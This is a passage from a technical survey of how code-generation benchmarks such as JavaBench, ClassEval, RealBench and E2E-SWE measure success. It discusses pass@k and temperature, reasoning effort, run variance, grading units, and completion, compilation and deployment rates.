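| MBPP Pro | 51.9 | 48.1 | 33.9 | 42.1 |

In seven of the ten comparisons, pass@5 is lower than pass@1. This would be impossible if both scores came from the same attempts, because the best of five attempts can't score below their average. Shao and colleagues explain that the higher temperature made individual answers worse, and that these models then often replied in prose without any code.

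The change also affects which model looks better. Dream-Coder leads on KodCode, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro by pass@1, and DiffuCoder leads on all three by pass@5. The KodCode reversal comes from a handful of programs, but on HumanEval Pro each lead is about nine points. DiffuCoder probably leads by pass@5 because a temperature of 0.4 reduces its accuracy less, not because it produces a greater variety of good solutions.

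The same temperature did no such damage on ClassEval after Shao and colleagues had trained the models to plan. The models first list a program's parts and the names they share, then write all the parts at the same time. The share of completely correct classes rose from 14% at pass@1 to 18% at pass@5 for Dream-Coder, and from 13% to 20% for DiffuCoder. The best temperature therefore depends on the model and its training as well as on k. Codex's 0.2 and 0.8 are reasonable values to try first, but a designer should tune the temperature for each model and each k on separate tasks, as Shao and colleagues did for several of their other settings.

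Their results also show a problem with applying "at least one of k" to single tests. On ClassEval, they counted a test as passed if any of the five answers passed it. DiffuCoder with planning passed 64.0% of tests by this rule, but only 20.0% of classes had an answer that passed every test. In the maze game, one attempt could pass only the wall test, another only the move test and a third only the win test. The pass@k score for tests would then be 100%, even though no attempt produced a working game.

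### JavaBench with one attempt and with five

Cao and colleagues used nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.2, but they don't give the top-p value. The table shows how the five models' average scores (in per cent) changed between k = 1 and k = 5 with the selected context and holistic synthesis.

| Grading | Measure | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise | Compilation | 72.33 | 84.43 |
| Class-wise | Pass | 70.92 | 84.43 |
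| Test-wise | Compilation | 34.95 | 51.23 |
| Test-wise | Pass | 27.40 | 48.24 |
| Project-wise | Pass | 0 | 0 |

Extra attempts helped most with test-wise grading, where generated classes have to work together. Most of that gain came from code that compiled in at least one of the five attempts. In class-wise grading, the compilation and pass rates were identical at k = 5, which suggests that nearly every class that compiled at least once also passed its tests at least once.

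Still, a Pass@5 of 48.24% is low. If every test unit had the same 27.40% chance of success and the attempts were independent, Pass@5 would be about 80%. The successes must have been concentrated in certain units, while others failed every time. On Jeson Mor, for example, four of the five models had a test-wise Pass@1 of zero. Since Pass@1 averages all five attempts, their Pass@5 on that project must also be zero. Some units may have been too hard for these models. The low temperature may also have led the models to repeat their mistakes. Cao and colleagues did not run a comparison at a higher temperature, which could separate the two explanations.

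The project-wise zeros are less surprising. If each of ten generated classes works 71% of the time and their faults are independent, all ten work together in about 3% of attempts, and at least one of five attempts succeeds about 15% of the time. Real faults aren't independent, but the calculation shows that five attempts are unlikely to produce a working large project when single classes fail this often.

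Cao and colleagues report a Pass@5 of 41.17% in an early version of their abstract and 48.24% in a later one. The later figure matches the detailed results. They write "at most" in both versions, but 48.24% is an average over five models, so the best model may have scored higher.

Cao and colleagues also do not say how they combined the five answers for one class with the five answers for another. Suppose that a model gets `Player` right in its first and second answers and `Board` right in its third and fourth. If the script combines answers with the same number, it builds five projects, the move test fails in all of them, and the task counts as unsolved at k = 5. If the script tries every combination, it builds 25 projects, the move test passes in four, and the task counts as solved.

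With five answers for each of ten generated classes, a project would have almost ten million combinations, so calling the result "pass@5" would be misleading. Combining answers by number, with all the first answers in one project, all the second answers in another, and so on, gives five attempts in the usual sense. The question of how to combine answers does not arise when the model writes the whole project in every attempt, as agents do in the newer benchmarks.

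### Greedy runs, default settings and reasoning effort

Later benchmarks have mostly moved away from JavaBench's settings, but not towards a common standard.

| Benchmark | Randomness or effort | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| JavaBench | Nucleus sampling, temperature 0.2 | 5 |
| RealBench | Greedy decoding | 1 |
| ProgramBench | Each provider's default settings | Not specified |
| E2E-SWE | Strongest reasoning effort that runs reliably | 4 |

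Li and colleagues used greedy decoding and one solution per task for all their RealBench experiments. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it tests only one of the many programs the model might write and doesn't show how often the model would succeed if users ran it with ordinary settings. Repeatability can also give a false sense of precision, because getting the same score twice doesn't make a small difference between two models meaningful.

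A greedy run on a small benchmark also produces coarse scores. In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own tested answers and compared it with others on ClassEval, using greedy decoding. Three models tied at 27.0%, since the benchmark has only 100 classes. Averaging several sampled attempts might have separated them. Scores within a single paper may also come from quite different sampling settings. For other tests, Wei and colleagues drew 20 answers at temperature 0.2 for code editing, 40 at the same temperature for data science, and 100 at temperature 1.0 to measure how fast the code ran.

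Yang and colleagues ran all nine models in ProgramBench with their providers' default settings. This is close to how most people use the models, and it avoids tuning one model more carefully than another. It is sometimes the only option, since some providers have fixed the temperature for their reasoning models. But defaults differ between providers and may change over time, so the score describes the model together with its defaults on a certain date. A benchmark should record that date and any values the provider discloses.

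For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, the main setting is now often the reasoning effort. It controls how much of this intermediate text the model produces. Providers offer a few named levels, such as low, high, xhigh and max. Ding and colleagues varied the level for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on E2E-SWE. With each increase from low to xhigh, both models produced more tokens and solved more tasks. Going from xhigh to max made Claude Opus 4.8 use considerably more tokens without solving more tasks. The limit of 128,000 output tokens per request doesn't explain this, because only four tasks reached it.

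Since effort can change the score this much, a comparison has to settle how much effort each model gets. Ding and colleagues chose the strongest level at which each model ran reliably within the token limit. This meant max for GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh for Claude Opus 5 and high for Claude Fable 5, which often exceeded the limit at xhigh. The names of the levels say little about the actual amount of work:

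| Model | Effort | Tasks solved | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | xhigh | 67.7% | 263,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | high | 65.3% | 175,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 61.2% | 92,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | xhigh | 43.1% | 231,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol at max used about a third as many tokens as Claude Opus 5 at xhigh. Which is better depends on whether the user cares only about the result or also about time and money. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Claude Fable 5, but it ran at a higher effort level, and both models in the effort experiment improved between those levels. The order of the top two could therefore be due to the token limit.

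Cost also limits the number of attempts. In ProgramBench, one attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 on average, so one run over all 200 tasks cost about $5,400, and five would cost about $27,000. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81, about a seventh as much. Comparing the two models at pass@1 or pass@5 therefore gives them the same number of attempts but very different budgets. A designer who wants to know which model gives the most working software for the money should fix the budget instead of k.

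### How much repeated runs vary

An agent's results can vary more between runs than those of a model that writes a single answer, because a random choice in the first few turns, such as which programming language to use or how to split the code into files, affects everything that follows. Slow responses from a provider can also use up part of a time limit. Averaging scores over several runs reduces the effect of chance.

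Ding and colleagues ran every model four times on all 186 tasks of E2E-SWE and published the averages, but not the spread between runs. The maximum spread can still be calculated if results on different tasks are independent. The spread is largest when a model has the same chance of solving every task, and zero when it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. For a score of about two thirds, the standard deviation is at most 3.5 points for a single run and about 1.7 points for the average of four runs. The standard deviation of the difference between two such averages is at most about 2.4 points.

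The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 is no larger than that, so it could plausibly be due to chance alone. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 6.5-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores from a single run can be too noisy to separate models that perform similarly. Ding and colleagues ran each model once on NL2Repo-Bench, where most models solved about a tenth of the 104 tasks. The standard deviation of such a score can be nearly three percentage points, or about three tasks, which is more than the gap between many of the models. More runs would reduce this error, but not the separate uncertainty from having only 104 projects.

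An average also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Two models could each have a pass@1 of 50%, averaged over four runs, with model X solving the same half of the tasks every time and model Y solving each task in exactly two runs. Pass@4 would then be 50% for X and 100% for Y, while the share of tasks solved in all four runs would be 50% for X and zero for Y. Model Y is the better choice for someone who can test the results and try again. For someone who gets only one attempt, the two are equally likely to succeed, but X has the advantage that its past results show which tasks it can handle.

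The most useful results to publish are the numbers of attempts and successes for each task. Readers can use these counts to calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts, the share of tasks solved every time, and an estimate of the variation between runs. To make the attempts repeatable, a benchmark should also give the exact model version, the temperature and top-p or a note that the provider's defaults applied, the reasoning effort, and the limits on tokens, turns and time. If the model writes the parts of a project separately, the benchmark should also give the rule for combining them into one attempt.

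## Choosing the unit to grade: one class, one test or the whole project

Once a model has written its classes, the grader has to decide how many of them to run together, and this choice greatly affects the scores. With the selected context and holistic synthesis, 72.33% of JavaBench's class-wise projects compiled, compared with 34.95% of its test-wise projects. In project-wise grading, no model passed any project under any setting.

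### The three procedures

Cao and colleagues have a reference solution for every game, so a script can replace any class in it with the model's version. Class-wise grading replaces one class at a time:

1. Copy the reference solution and replace one class with the generated version.
2. Check that the class has no missing code, compile the copy, and run the tests that involve the class.
3. Repeat this for every generated class and average the results.

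Test-wise grading starts from the tests:

1. Choose a test unit and find the classes it involves.
2. Copy the reference solution and replace all of those classes with the generated versions.
3. Check for missing code, compile the copy, and run that test unit.
4. Repeat this for every test unit and average the results.

Project-wise grading uses no reference code to fill gaps:

1. Put all the generated classes into the project.
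2. Check for missing code, compile the project, and run every test.
3. Count the project as passed only if all of this succeeds.

Suppose a model writes `Board` and `Game` correctly in the maze game, but its `Player` calls `isEmpty`, a method that `Board` doesn't have. The table shows every check that the three procedures make.

| Grading | Check | Generated classes | Reference classes | Compiles | Result |
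|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise | `Board` | `Board` | `Player`, `Game` | Yes | Passes all three tests |
| Class-wise | `Player` | `Player` | `Board`, `Game` | No | Fails |
| Class-wise | `Game` | `Game` | `Board`, `Player` | Yes | Passes the win test |
| Test-wise | Wall test | `Board` | `Player`, `Game` | Yes | Passes |
| Test-wise | Move test | `Board`, `Player` | `Game` | No | Fails |
| Test-wise | Win test | `Board`, `Game` | `Player` | Yes | Passes |
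| Project-wise | Whole project | All three | None | No | Fails |

Class-wise and test-wise grading both give two out of three here, and project-wise grading gives zero. The win test passes in test-wise grading because it uses a mock player, so the reference `Player` can stay in the project, which then compiles.

The first two scores agree only because few tests need `Player`. If a different class fails to compile, the scores are:

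| Class that fails to compile | Class-wise | Test-wise | Project-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Player` | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| `Game` | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| `Board` | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

All three tests need `Board`, so a model that makes a mistake in that class gets no points under test-wise grading. Class-wise grading gives the three classes equal weight.

### What JavaBench counts as one test

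Cao and colleagues say that test-wise grading goes through all the test cases, and the four projects have 396 tests. However, the percentages they report suggest that the script makes far fewer checks.

With five answers and n test units, each model gets 5n checks, and its compilation rate is the share that compile. Pipe Mania's test-wise compilation rates, such as 17.5%, 60% and 75%, are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 checks, or eight units. If each of the project's 55 tests were a unit, there would be 275 checks, and a rate of 17.5% would require 48.125 of them to compile. The same reasoning rules out single tests as the unit for Jeson Mor and Inertia. Sokoban's rates could come from its 70 separate tests, but only if the number of compiled checks were always a multiple of ten. The table gives the smallest number of units that fits each project's rates.

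| Project | Graded classes | Test units | Tests | Tests per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe Mania | 10 | 8 | 55 | 6.9 |
| Jeson Mor | 14 | 11 | 49 | 4.5 |
| Inertia | 14 | 17 | 222 | 13.1 |
| Sokoban | 7 | 7 | 70 | 10.0 |
| All four | 45 | 43 | 396 | 9.2 |

A unit is most likely a whole test class. Java programmers usually collect the tests for one class in a matching test class, and the Sokoban test that uses a mock game state belongs to `TerminalSokobanGameTest`. The GitHub user borische1322 published the instructions for a 2021 university assignment on Inertia in *COMP3021 PA1*. This assignment is probably the source of JavaBench's version, since it has 225 tests. The instructions list test files such as `GameBoardTest` and `GameControllerTest`, each of which matches a class in the game.

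The pass rates also fit this explanation. GPT-3.5's test-wise pass rate on Pipe Mania is 62.29%, which would be 24.9 of 40 checks. A fraction like this can arise if a unit contains several tests and is scored by the share that pass. *Can AI Beat Undergraduates in Entry-level Java Assignments?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the JavaBench paper, reports somewhat different scores that fit the same numbers of classes and units. Neither version states these numbers, so they are inferred.

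The size of the unit matters because a test class usually involves more classes than any single test in it. If the whole test class is the unit, one faulty class can stop tests that never use it. If the maze game's three tests formed one unit, that unit would involve all three classes, and test-wise grading would use the same code as project-wise grading. A designer can therefore raise or lower test-wise scores just by regrouping the tests. Designers who report such scores should state how many units the benchmark has and which classes each one involves.

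### Why scores fall as the unit grows

A larger unit contains more classes that can fail. Suppose that each generated class compiles with a probability of 0.7233, that the classes fail independently, and that every test unit involves m of them. The chance that a unit compiles is then 0.7233 to the power m. To match the measured test-wise rate, m has to be

`m = ln(0.3495) / ln(0.7233) = 3.2`

So if failures were independent, an average of about three generated classes per test unit would explain the drop from 72% to 35%. The rates in the first version of the paper, 70.61% and 32.38%, give the same value of m. But repeating the calculation for each project shows that the average is misleading. The rates below are percentages averaged over the five models.

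| Project | Class-wise compilation | Test-wise compilation | Implied classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe Mania | 73.6 | 49.5 | 2.3 |
| Jeson Mor | 71.4 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| Inertia | 79.1 | 52.9 | 2.7 |
| Sokoban | 65.1 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| All four | 72.3 | 35.0 | 3.2 |

Without Jeson Mor, m would be about 2.5. Jeson Mor's classes compiled about as often as Pipe Mania's, but its test units hardly ever compiled. In test-wise grading, DeepSeek-Coder 33B compiled 10 of 55 checks, and the other four models compiled none of their 220. If each unit involved five classes that failed independently, those four models would have compiled about 37.

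The likely reason is that many test units share a class that the models usually get wrong. In the maze game, the average test-wise score is 44% if each of the three classes is equally likely to be the broken one, and zero if it is always `Board`. Sharing alone wouldn't lower the average. If all classes are equally likely to fail, a unit with three classes has the same chance of compiling whether or not other units use those classes too. Sharing would only make the results more extreme, because many units would pass or fail together.

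Cao and colleagues don't explain the zeros for Jeson Mor, but one of their example compilation errors shows how they could arise. A generated `Knight` class reads the private `player` field of its parent class `Piece` directly instead of calling `getPlayer`. Knights are the pieces in this game, so most tests that set up a board probably need the class. If a model repeats this mistake in all five answers, nearly every test unit fails each time, while class-wise grading loses only one class in 14.

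Compilation rates can also be higher in test-wise grading than in class-wise grading. With incremental synthesis on Pipe Mania, DeepSeek-Coder 33B had a compilation rate of 55% test-wise and 54% class-wise, probably because its faulty classes appeared in few test units.

The two versions of the paper show how much a few classes can matter. In the first version, Phind-CodeLlama's Pipe Mania classes compiled in 41 of 50 class-wise checks, and its test units compiled in 18 of 40. In the later version, the classes compiled in 43 of 50 checks and the test units in 32 of 40. The class-wise rate rose by four percentage points and the test-wise rate by 35.

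Failures also repeat from one attempt to the next, which helps to explain the project-wise zeros. GPT-3.5 had a class-wise pass rate of 85.87% on Pipe Mania. If its ten classes had failed independently, about 22% of its whole projects would have worked, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts would have been 71%, but all five failed. Seven of the 50 class-wise checks didn't compile. If five of those failures came from the same class, that class alone was enough to break every project.

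### What each unit can show

Class-wise grading is the best of the three for locating faults. In one case from Cao and colleagues, a model's `JesonMor` class always returned an empty list of available moves. The fault was in that method, but the crash came in the code that picks a random move, because Java can't choose a random index from an empty list. Class-wise grading would run a generated player class with the reference `JesonMor`, so the player class wouldn't lose points for a fault in the model's `JesonMor`.

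Teachers face the same problem. In the Inertia assignment that borische1322 published, a faulty `GameBoard` could disable some or all of the tests for `GameBoardController`, which depends on it. The grader promised to review such submissions by hand and give some points back if the controller was correct. Class-wise grading does much the same automatically.

The drawback is that the reference code can hide mistakes. Suppose the description of `isFree` doesn't mention squares outside the maze. The reference `isFree` returns false for them, and the reference `move` also checks for the edge before it calls `isFree`. The model's `isFree` instead stops with an error for any square outside the maze, and its `move` doesn't check for the edge. Each class works when the other comes from the reference solution:

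- The generated `Board` works with the reference `Player`, which never asks about a square outside the maze.
- The generated `Player` works with the reference `Board`, which returns false at the edge.
- With both generated classes, the game crashes when the player tries to leave the maze.

Both classes pass in class-wise grading. Test-wise grading finds the problem if a test moves a player off the edge. The same applies to any mismatch between classes over what a value means or which class should check it. Avoiding such mismatches is among the main difficulties of writing a project with many classes. A high class-wise score therefore shows that a model can write classes that fit into a correct project, but not that the classes it writes fit together.

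Test-wise grading also gives more weight to the classes that more tests use. This is often reasonable, since a fault in `Board` does more damage to the game than one in a rarely used menu. But the weights depend on which tests the benchmark includes and how many mock objects they use. A mock player removes `Player` from the classes a test involves, which makes the unit easier to pass. And when a unit fails, the score doesn't show which of its classes was responsible.

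Project-wise grading is closest to how people use software, because a user has no reference solution to repair the program with. It is also the only one of the three that can't give a good score to a program that doesn't start. But it can't distinguish between models that all fail. Cao and colleagues use the zero scores to argue for smaller units, and they are right that class-wise and test-wise scores reveal differences that the zeros hide. The zeros are still evidence that none of the five models could be relied on to finish a project of this size, even though most of their classes worked.

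Zero scores are weaker evidence that a model could never succeed. Each model made 20 attempts per setting, five at each of four projects. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time. Adding projects would help more than adding attempts, since a model often repeats its mistakes on the same project.

The choice of unit also complicates the comparison with students, whose mean score was 90.93. Their programs ran without any reference classes, which is stricter than test-wise grading, as Cao and colleagues point out. But students received partial credit for the tests they passed, which is more lenient than the all-or-nothing project-wise score. A closer comparison would run each model's whole project and report the share of tests it passes. Even then, students, unlike the models, could compile their code before handing it in.

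The case for project-wise grading is stronger for current models than it was in 2024. The best agents solve about two thirds of the projects in E2E-SWE completely, so an all-or-nothing score can now separate these agents. A designer whose benchmark provides a skeleton can use that score as the main result and add class-wise and test-wise scores to explain the failures. If most classes pass on their own but few test units do, the designer can check whether the failed units have a class in common. If they do, the model may have made one damaging mistake. If they don't, its classes probably fit together poorly in many places. Models can also rank differently under different grading units, so the designer should choose the main score before running the models.

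The three procedures differ little in running time for a benchmark of this size. If the inferred numbers are right, grading one set of answers for all four JavaBench projects takes 45 builds class-wise, 43 test-wise and four project-wise. With five answers per class, the totals are 225, 215 and 20 builds per model and setting. The difference could matter for large programs that take many minutes to compile.

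### Single methods and sequences of methods

The same choice arises inside a single class. Du and colleagues' ClassEval has method-level tests, which call one method, and class-level tests, which call several in sequence. It reports results by method and by class.

Failures compound here too. ClassEval's classes have about four methods each. If a model got each method right 80% of the time and the failures were independent, about 40% of its classes would be completely correct. The same code could therefore score 80% by method and about 40% by class.

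ClassEval's method-level tests run on the class that the model wrote, without the reference code that JavaBench's class-wise grading supplies, so a fault in one method can make the test of another fail. For example, in JavaBench's Pipe Mania project, the variable `count` in `CellStack` should hold the number of undos. One model's `push` method, which stores a move, also increased `count`, as if it held the number of stored moves. The model's `getUndoCount` correctly returned `count`. A test that stores one move and then calls `getUndoCount` would get one instead of zero, so the failure would appear under `getUndoCount` although the mistake is in `push`. A test of `push` that checks only whether the move was stored would pass.

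Class-level tests are needed to catch faults that appear only after several calls. Suppose `Player` keeps a list of earlier squares so that the user can undo moves. `move` adds each square to the end of the list, but `undo` takes one from the front. `undo` works after one move because the list has only one entry, but after two moves it sends the player back to the wrong square. Separate tests of `move` and `undo` could both pass, while a test that makes two moves and then an undo would fail.

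A designer could apply JavaBench's approach to methods by putting one generated method at a time into the reference class. This would locate the fault in `push`, because the reference `getUndoCount` would return the wrong number only when the generated `push` was present. But this works only if the generated and reference methods use the stored data in the same way. If the reference `move` and `undo` both used the front of the list, a correct generated `move` that used the end would fail when paired with the reference `undo`. Classes are usually easier to swap than methods because they interact mainly through their public methods, so a generated class can store its data differently from the reference class.

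### When there is nothing to replace

Class-wise and test-wise grading depend on three conditions. Every generated class must have a counterpart in the reference solution, the two must have the same methods with the same inputs and outputs, and they must divide the work the same way. JavaBench's skeleton guarantees the first condition and most of the second, and its comments help with the third.

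A model that starts with an empty workspace may meet none of them. Suppose it writes the whole maze game as a single class, `MazeGame`. The grader can't replace the reference `Board` with anything, because the code that stores the maze is mixed with the code that moves the player. Replacing all three reference classes with `MazeGame` would be project-wise grading. Test-wise grading fails for the same reason, since the grader can't tell which parts of `MazeGame` the wall test needs.

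Even when the names match, a generated class may not work with the reference classes. The model might write a class called `Board` with a method `isFree`, but also have `Board` track the player's position, which the reference `Player` stores itself. Combining the two would create two records of the position, which could disagree after the first move. The resulting failure wouldn't show whether the model's own game works. In ProgramBench, the model may also choose a different programming language from the original, which makes swapping individual classes even less practical.

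Even with a skeleton, class-wise grading can reject a working program. Suppose a model adds a public method `isInside` to `Board` and calls it from `Player`. The generated classes work together, but the generated `Player` doesn't compile with the reference `Board`, which has no such method, so class-wise grading gives a lower score than project-wise grading. This matters more for agents that write and revise a whole project than for JavaBench's models, which completed one class per answer and had less chance to coordinate such changes.

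The Inertia assignment had a rule that prevents most of these cases. It strongly discouraged students from adding non-private methods, and its 86 "sanity tests" checked for forbidden changes such as new public methods. Students who failed any of these tests got zero for all the other tests, which made up 80% of the grade. A benchmark that relies on substitution could add a similar check, though a warning or a separate score would be fairer than a zero if the project otherwise works.

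RealBench's class diagrams fix the classes and their methods in advance, so substitution would be possible in principle. NL2Repo-Bench fixes only the folders and the functions that its tests call. A grader might be able to replace a self-contained part behind those functions, but the code they rely on may be divided quite differently. For E2E-SWE and ProgramBench, a grader can generally run only the whole program.

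Such benchmarks can still show roughly where a program fails if their tests are grouped by feature. The maze game could have separate scores for loading a maze, moving and winning. These groups describe what the user can do, so they work for any internal structure. They don't isolate faults as well as substitution does, because a game that can't load a maze will also fail every test of movement. Where possible, a designer can reduce this problem by starting some tests from a small built-in maze, so that movement can be tested even if loading doesn't work.

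## Measuring whether code is complete, compiles and passes

Once a grader has combined generated and reference classes into a project, JavaBench checks whether the generated code is complete, whether the project compiles and whether it passes the tests. Other benchmarks report similar percentages, but these can be compared only if they count the same things.

### Three nested checks

Cao and colleagues define completion as the share of TODO markers that the model has replaced with code, but their results suggest that the script counts whole classes. Pipe Mania appears to have ten graded classes, each with five answers, and all its completion rates are multiples of 2%, or one answer in 50. A class with one empty method therefore probably counts as unfinished, even if the model has written all the other methods.

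The compilation rate is the share of assembled projects that are complete and also compile. The pass rate further requires the project to pass the relevant tests. For one check, let a be 1 if the code is complete and 0 if not, let b be 1 if it compiles and 0 if not, and let t be its test score, from 0 to 1. The three measures are then

`completion = a, compilation = a × b, pass = a × b × t`

and none can be larger than the one before it. Dividing one average by the previous one shows how much of the remaining credit survives a stage. With the selected context and holistic synthesis, the class-wise averages were 91.73% for completion, 72.33% for compilation and 70.92% for passing. So 79% of the complete classes compiled, and those that compiled kept 98% of their credit in the tests.

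These ratios can show where a model is weak. On Jeson Mor, the class-wise compilation rate was 58.57% for WizardCoder and 71.43% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. But WizardCoder finished only 70% of its classes, and 84% of those compiled, compared with 79% of the classes DeepSeek-Coder finished. WizardCoder's main problem on this project was leaving code out, although the classes it finished may have been the easier ones.

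Carrying failures forward matters because unfinished code can compile and even pass tests. In Pipe Mania's `CellStack`, the method `push` returns nothing, so Java accepts it with an empty body. The skeleton's `getUndoCount` returns zero until the model replaces it, so a test that expects zero undos in a new game would pass with the placeholder. JavaBench gives no credit for either. The drawback is that a class with nine working methods and one empty one scores the same as a class the model never started.

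### What each check catches

A completion error occurs when the model returns a class with a method body left blank. Cao and colleagues compare this to language models' known tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

Java's compiler doesn't sort its errors by cause, so Cao and colleagues examined them by hand. They describe three frequent mistakes:

- In Sokoban, `Move` is an abstract class, a template for specific moves such as `Up` and `Down`. Java doesn't allow a program to create an object directly from such a class. One model wrote `new Move(initiator, direction)` where it needed `new Move.Up(initiator)`.
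- In Jeson Mor, the generated `Knight` class read a private field of its parent class.
- One model checked whether a variable of type `Cell` held a `Player`, although `Player` is not a kind of `Cell`. Java rejects the check because the answer could never be yes.

All three errors contradict declarations elsewhere in the project, so the compiler can detect them without running the code. It can't detect that a method does something other than what its comment describes. The model that misread the comment in `CellStack` and counted stored moves as undos produced code that compiled. So did the model whose `JesonMor` method for available moves always returned an empty array. That method is a stub, a minimal stand-in for the real code. It counted as complete because it replaced the TODO, and it failed only when the game ran.

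Cao and colleagues also sorted the errors from the tests into 20 types. Failed assertions, where a result differs from the one the test expects, made up 50.75%, and illegal arguments, where code passes a method a value it can't accept, made up 25.88%. These are shares of error messages, not of mistakes in the code, since one faulty method can cause many tests to fail. Each message also describes where the program failed, which may be far from the fault, as it was with the empty array.

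### Why class-wise passing adds so little

The gap between compiling and passing is 1.4 points in class-wise grading and 7.6 points in test-wise grading. The table shows percentages averaged over the five models. The last column gives the share of credit that test-wise projects kept after compiling.

| Project | Class-wise compilation | Class-wise pass | Test-wise compilation | Test-wise pass | Credit kept |
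|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe Mania | 73.6 | 73.3 | 49.5 | 42.2 | 85.3 |
| Jeson Mor | 71.4 | 70.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 48.1 |
| Inertia | 79.1 | 78.6 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 99.9 |
| Sokoban | 65.1 | 61.4 | 33.7 | 12.7 | 37.8 |
| All four | 72.3 | 70.9 | 35.0 | 27.4 | 78.4 |

Part of the explanation is that the pass rate gives partial credit. WizardCoder's class-wise rates on Pipe Mania were 64.00% for compilation and 63.99% for passing. With 50 checks, one complete failure would lower the rate by two points. The observed drop of 0.01 points is possible only if a class that fails one test keeps its credit for the others. This drop is even smaller than failing one of the project's 55 tests would cause, perhaps because some tests run several times with different inputs and the script counts each run.

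Code with a compilation error therefore gets no credit for compiling, while code with a mistake in behaviour loses credit only for the tests that expose it. In class-wise grading, the models lost 19.4 points between completion and compilation, nearly 14 times as much as they lost in the tests. But compilation errors weren't necessarily 14 times as common. The classes that compiled lost 2% of their credit in the tests, which could mean that 2% of them failed every test or that 20% of them failed a tenth of their tests.

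Partial credit could also explain why the class-wise compilation and pass rates are equal at k = 5. If the script applies pass@k to each test separately, every test may have passed in at least one of the five answers without any single answer passing them all.

The reference code also accounts for some of the small gap. A class-wise project contains only one generated class, so many of its tests may run mostly reference code and never reach the fault. In Sokoban, test-wise grading exposed many failures that class-wise grading hid. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's classes compiled in 71.43% of class-wise checks and passed at a rate of 62.21%, which is 87% of the compilation rate. In test-wise grading, the same classes compiled in 54.29% of checks but passed at a rate of only 10.55%, which is 19% of the compilation rate. Either a fault in one class made the tests of other classes fail, or the generated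 classes didn't work together. With the maximum context, five more of this model's 35 test-wise checks compiled, but its total credit for passing rose by only about one check.

On Inertia, by contrast, compiling was nearly enough to pass. Three of the five models had identical test-wise rates for compilation and passing (70.59% for both GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 29.41% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B), so every one of their test units that compiled also passed all its tests. Part of the reason may be the sanity tests for forbidden changes, which made up 86 of the 225 tests in borische1322's version of the assignment. If JavaBench kept these tests, code that compiled and left the skeleton's declarations unchanged would pass them whatever its methods did. But the units that compiled must have passed the other tests too, so the models probably got the behaviour right in those units.

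With the same models and settings, the compilation rate was therefore an almost perfect substitute for the pass rate on Inertia but a poor one on Sokoban. A designer can't assume that a relationship found on one project will hold on the next.

### What replaces compilation in Python and in web services

*RepoRescue* (2026) tests whether agents can repair whole repositories with compatibility problems. It uses Java as well as Python, partly because Java's compiler separates two kinds of failure that are harder to tell apart in Python.

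A grader can import every Python file to find syntax errors, missing packages and files that can't load, but this doesn't run the code inside functions. For RealBench, Li and colleagues instead report an execution pass rate, the share of components (classes, methods and functions) that run successfully, and a completion rate, the share of required components that the model has written. They treat a method as incomplete if its body contains only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. Such a method runs without an error, so checking execution alone wouldn't show that it is incomplete.

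Execution and compilation also catch different faults. In one RealBench project, the files `quantum_comm.py` and `entanglement_manager.py` each imported the other, and the program failed to start. Java allows two classes to refer to each other. In another project, a function ended without returning its result. Python returned `None` instead, and only a test exposed the mistake. Java's compiler rejects a method that is declared to return a value but can end without doing so.

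Li and colleagues found that syntax and indentation errors, which Python detects before it runs a file, made up only 9.1% of the errors in failed tests. Type errors, often caused by calls with the wrong arguments, made up 14.3%, and a Java compiler would catch many of these. Failed assertions were 54.3%, close to their share in JavaBench.

Code that runs can still fail most of its tests. When GPT-4o wrote RealBench's largest projects in a single pass, it completed 92.15% of the components, and 81.45% ran, but the code passed only 13.51% of the tests.

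A web service, a program that waits for requests from other programs, has to install and start before anyone can test it. Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *RepoGenesis*, asked agents to write 22 such services in Python and eight in Java. Each service has several endpoints, which are the addresses and operations that other programs can use. Peng and colleagues report two measures besides test results:

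- API coverage is the share of required endpoints that appear in the source code. A script searches for the line that declares each endpoint, such as `@app.get` followed by its path, without running the program.
- The deployment success rate is the share of services that install the packages they depend on, initialise and start without an error.

API coverage is measured with a text search, which can't establish whether endpoints work. It is therefore closer to a completion rate than to the share of endpoints that work correctly, which is how Peng and colleagues describe it. The MetaGPT agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 included 73.04% of the endpoints in its Python services, but only 13.00% of those services deployed successfully.

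Deployment catches faults that compilation misses. Javalin, a Java framework for web services, changed how programs mark a variable part of an address, from `:id` to `{id}`. Agents often used the old form. The compiler accepts it because it is text inside quotation marks, but the service stops with an error when registering the address. A missing or faulty start script also prevents deployment, even if the rest of the code is correct.

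Deployment was more common in Java (41.67%) than in Python (28.41%) across all configurations. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Java's standardised build tools. The sample had only eight Java services, but the result shows that a stricter compiler doesn't necessarily make code harder to deploy.

*ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on moving existing Java applications from one framework to another. It checks deployment between compilation and testing and, like JavaBench, counts a failure at one stage as a failure at every later stage. On the five larger applications, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 87% for compilation, 40% for deployment and 12% for passing tests. Of the 75 points lost between compilation and testing, 47 were lost because applications that compiled didn't start. Without the deployment figure, a reader could mistake those failures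 for wrong behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it measures, in order | Does a failure carry forward? |
|---|---|---|
| JavaBench | Complete classes; projects that compile; tests passed | Yes |
| RealBench | Components written; components that run; tests passed | No |
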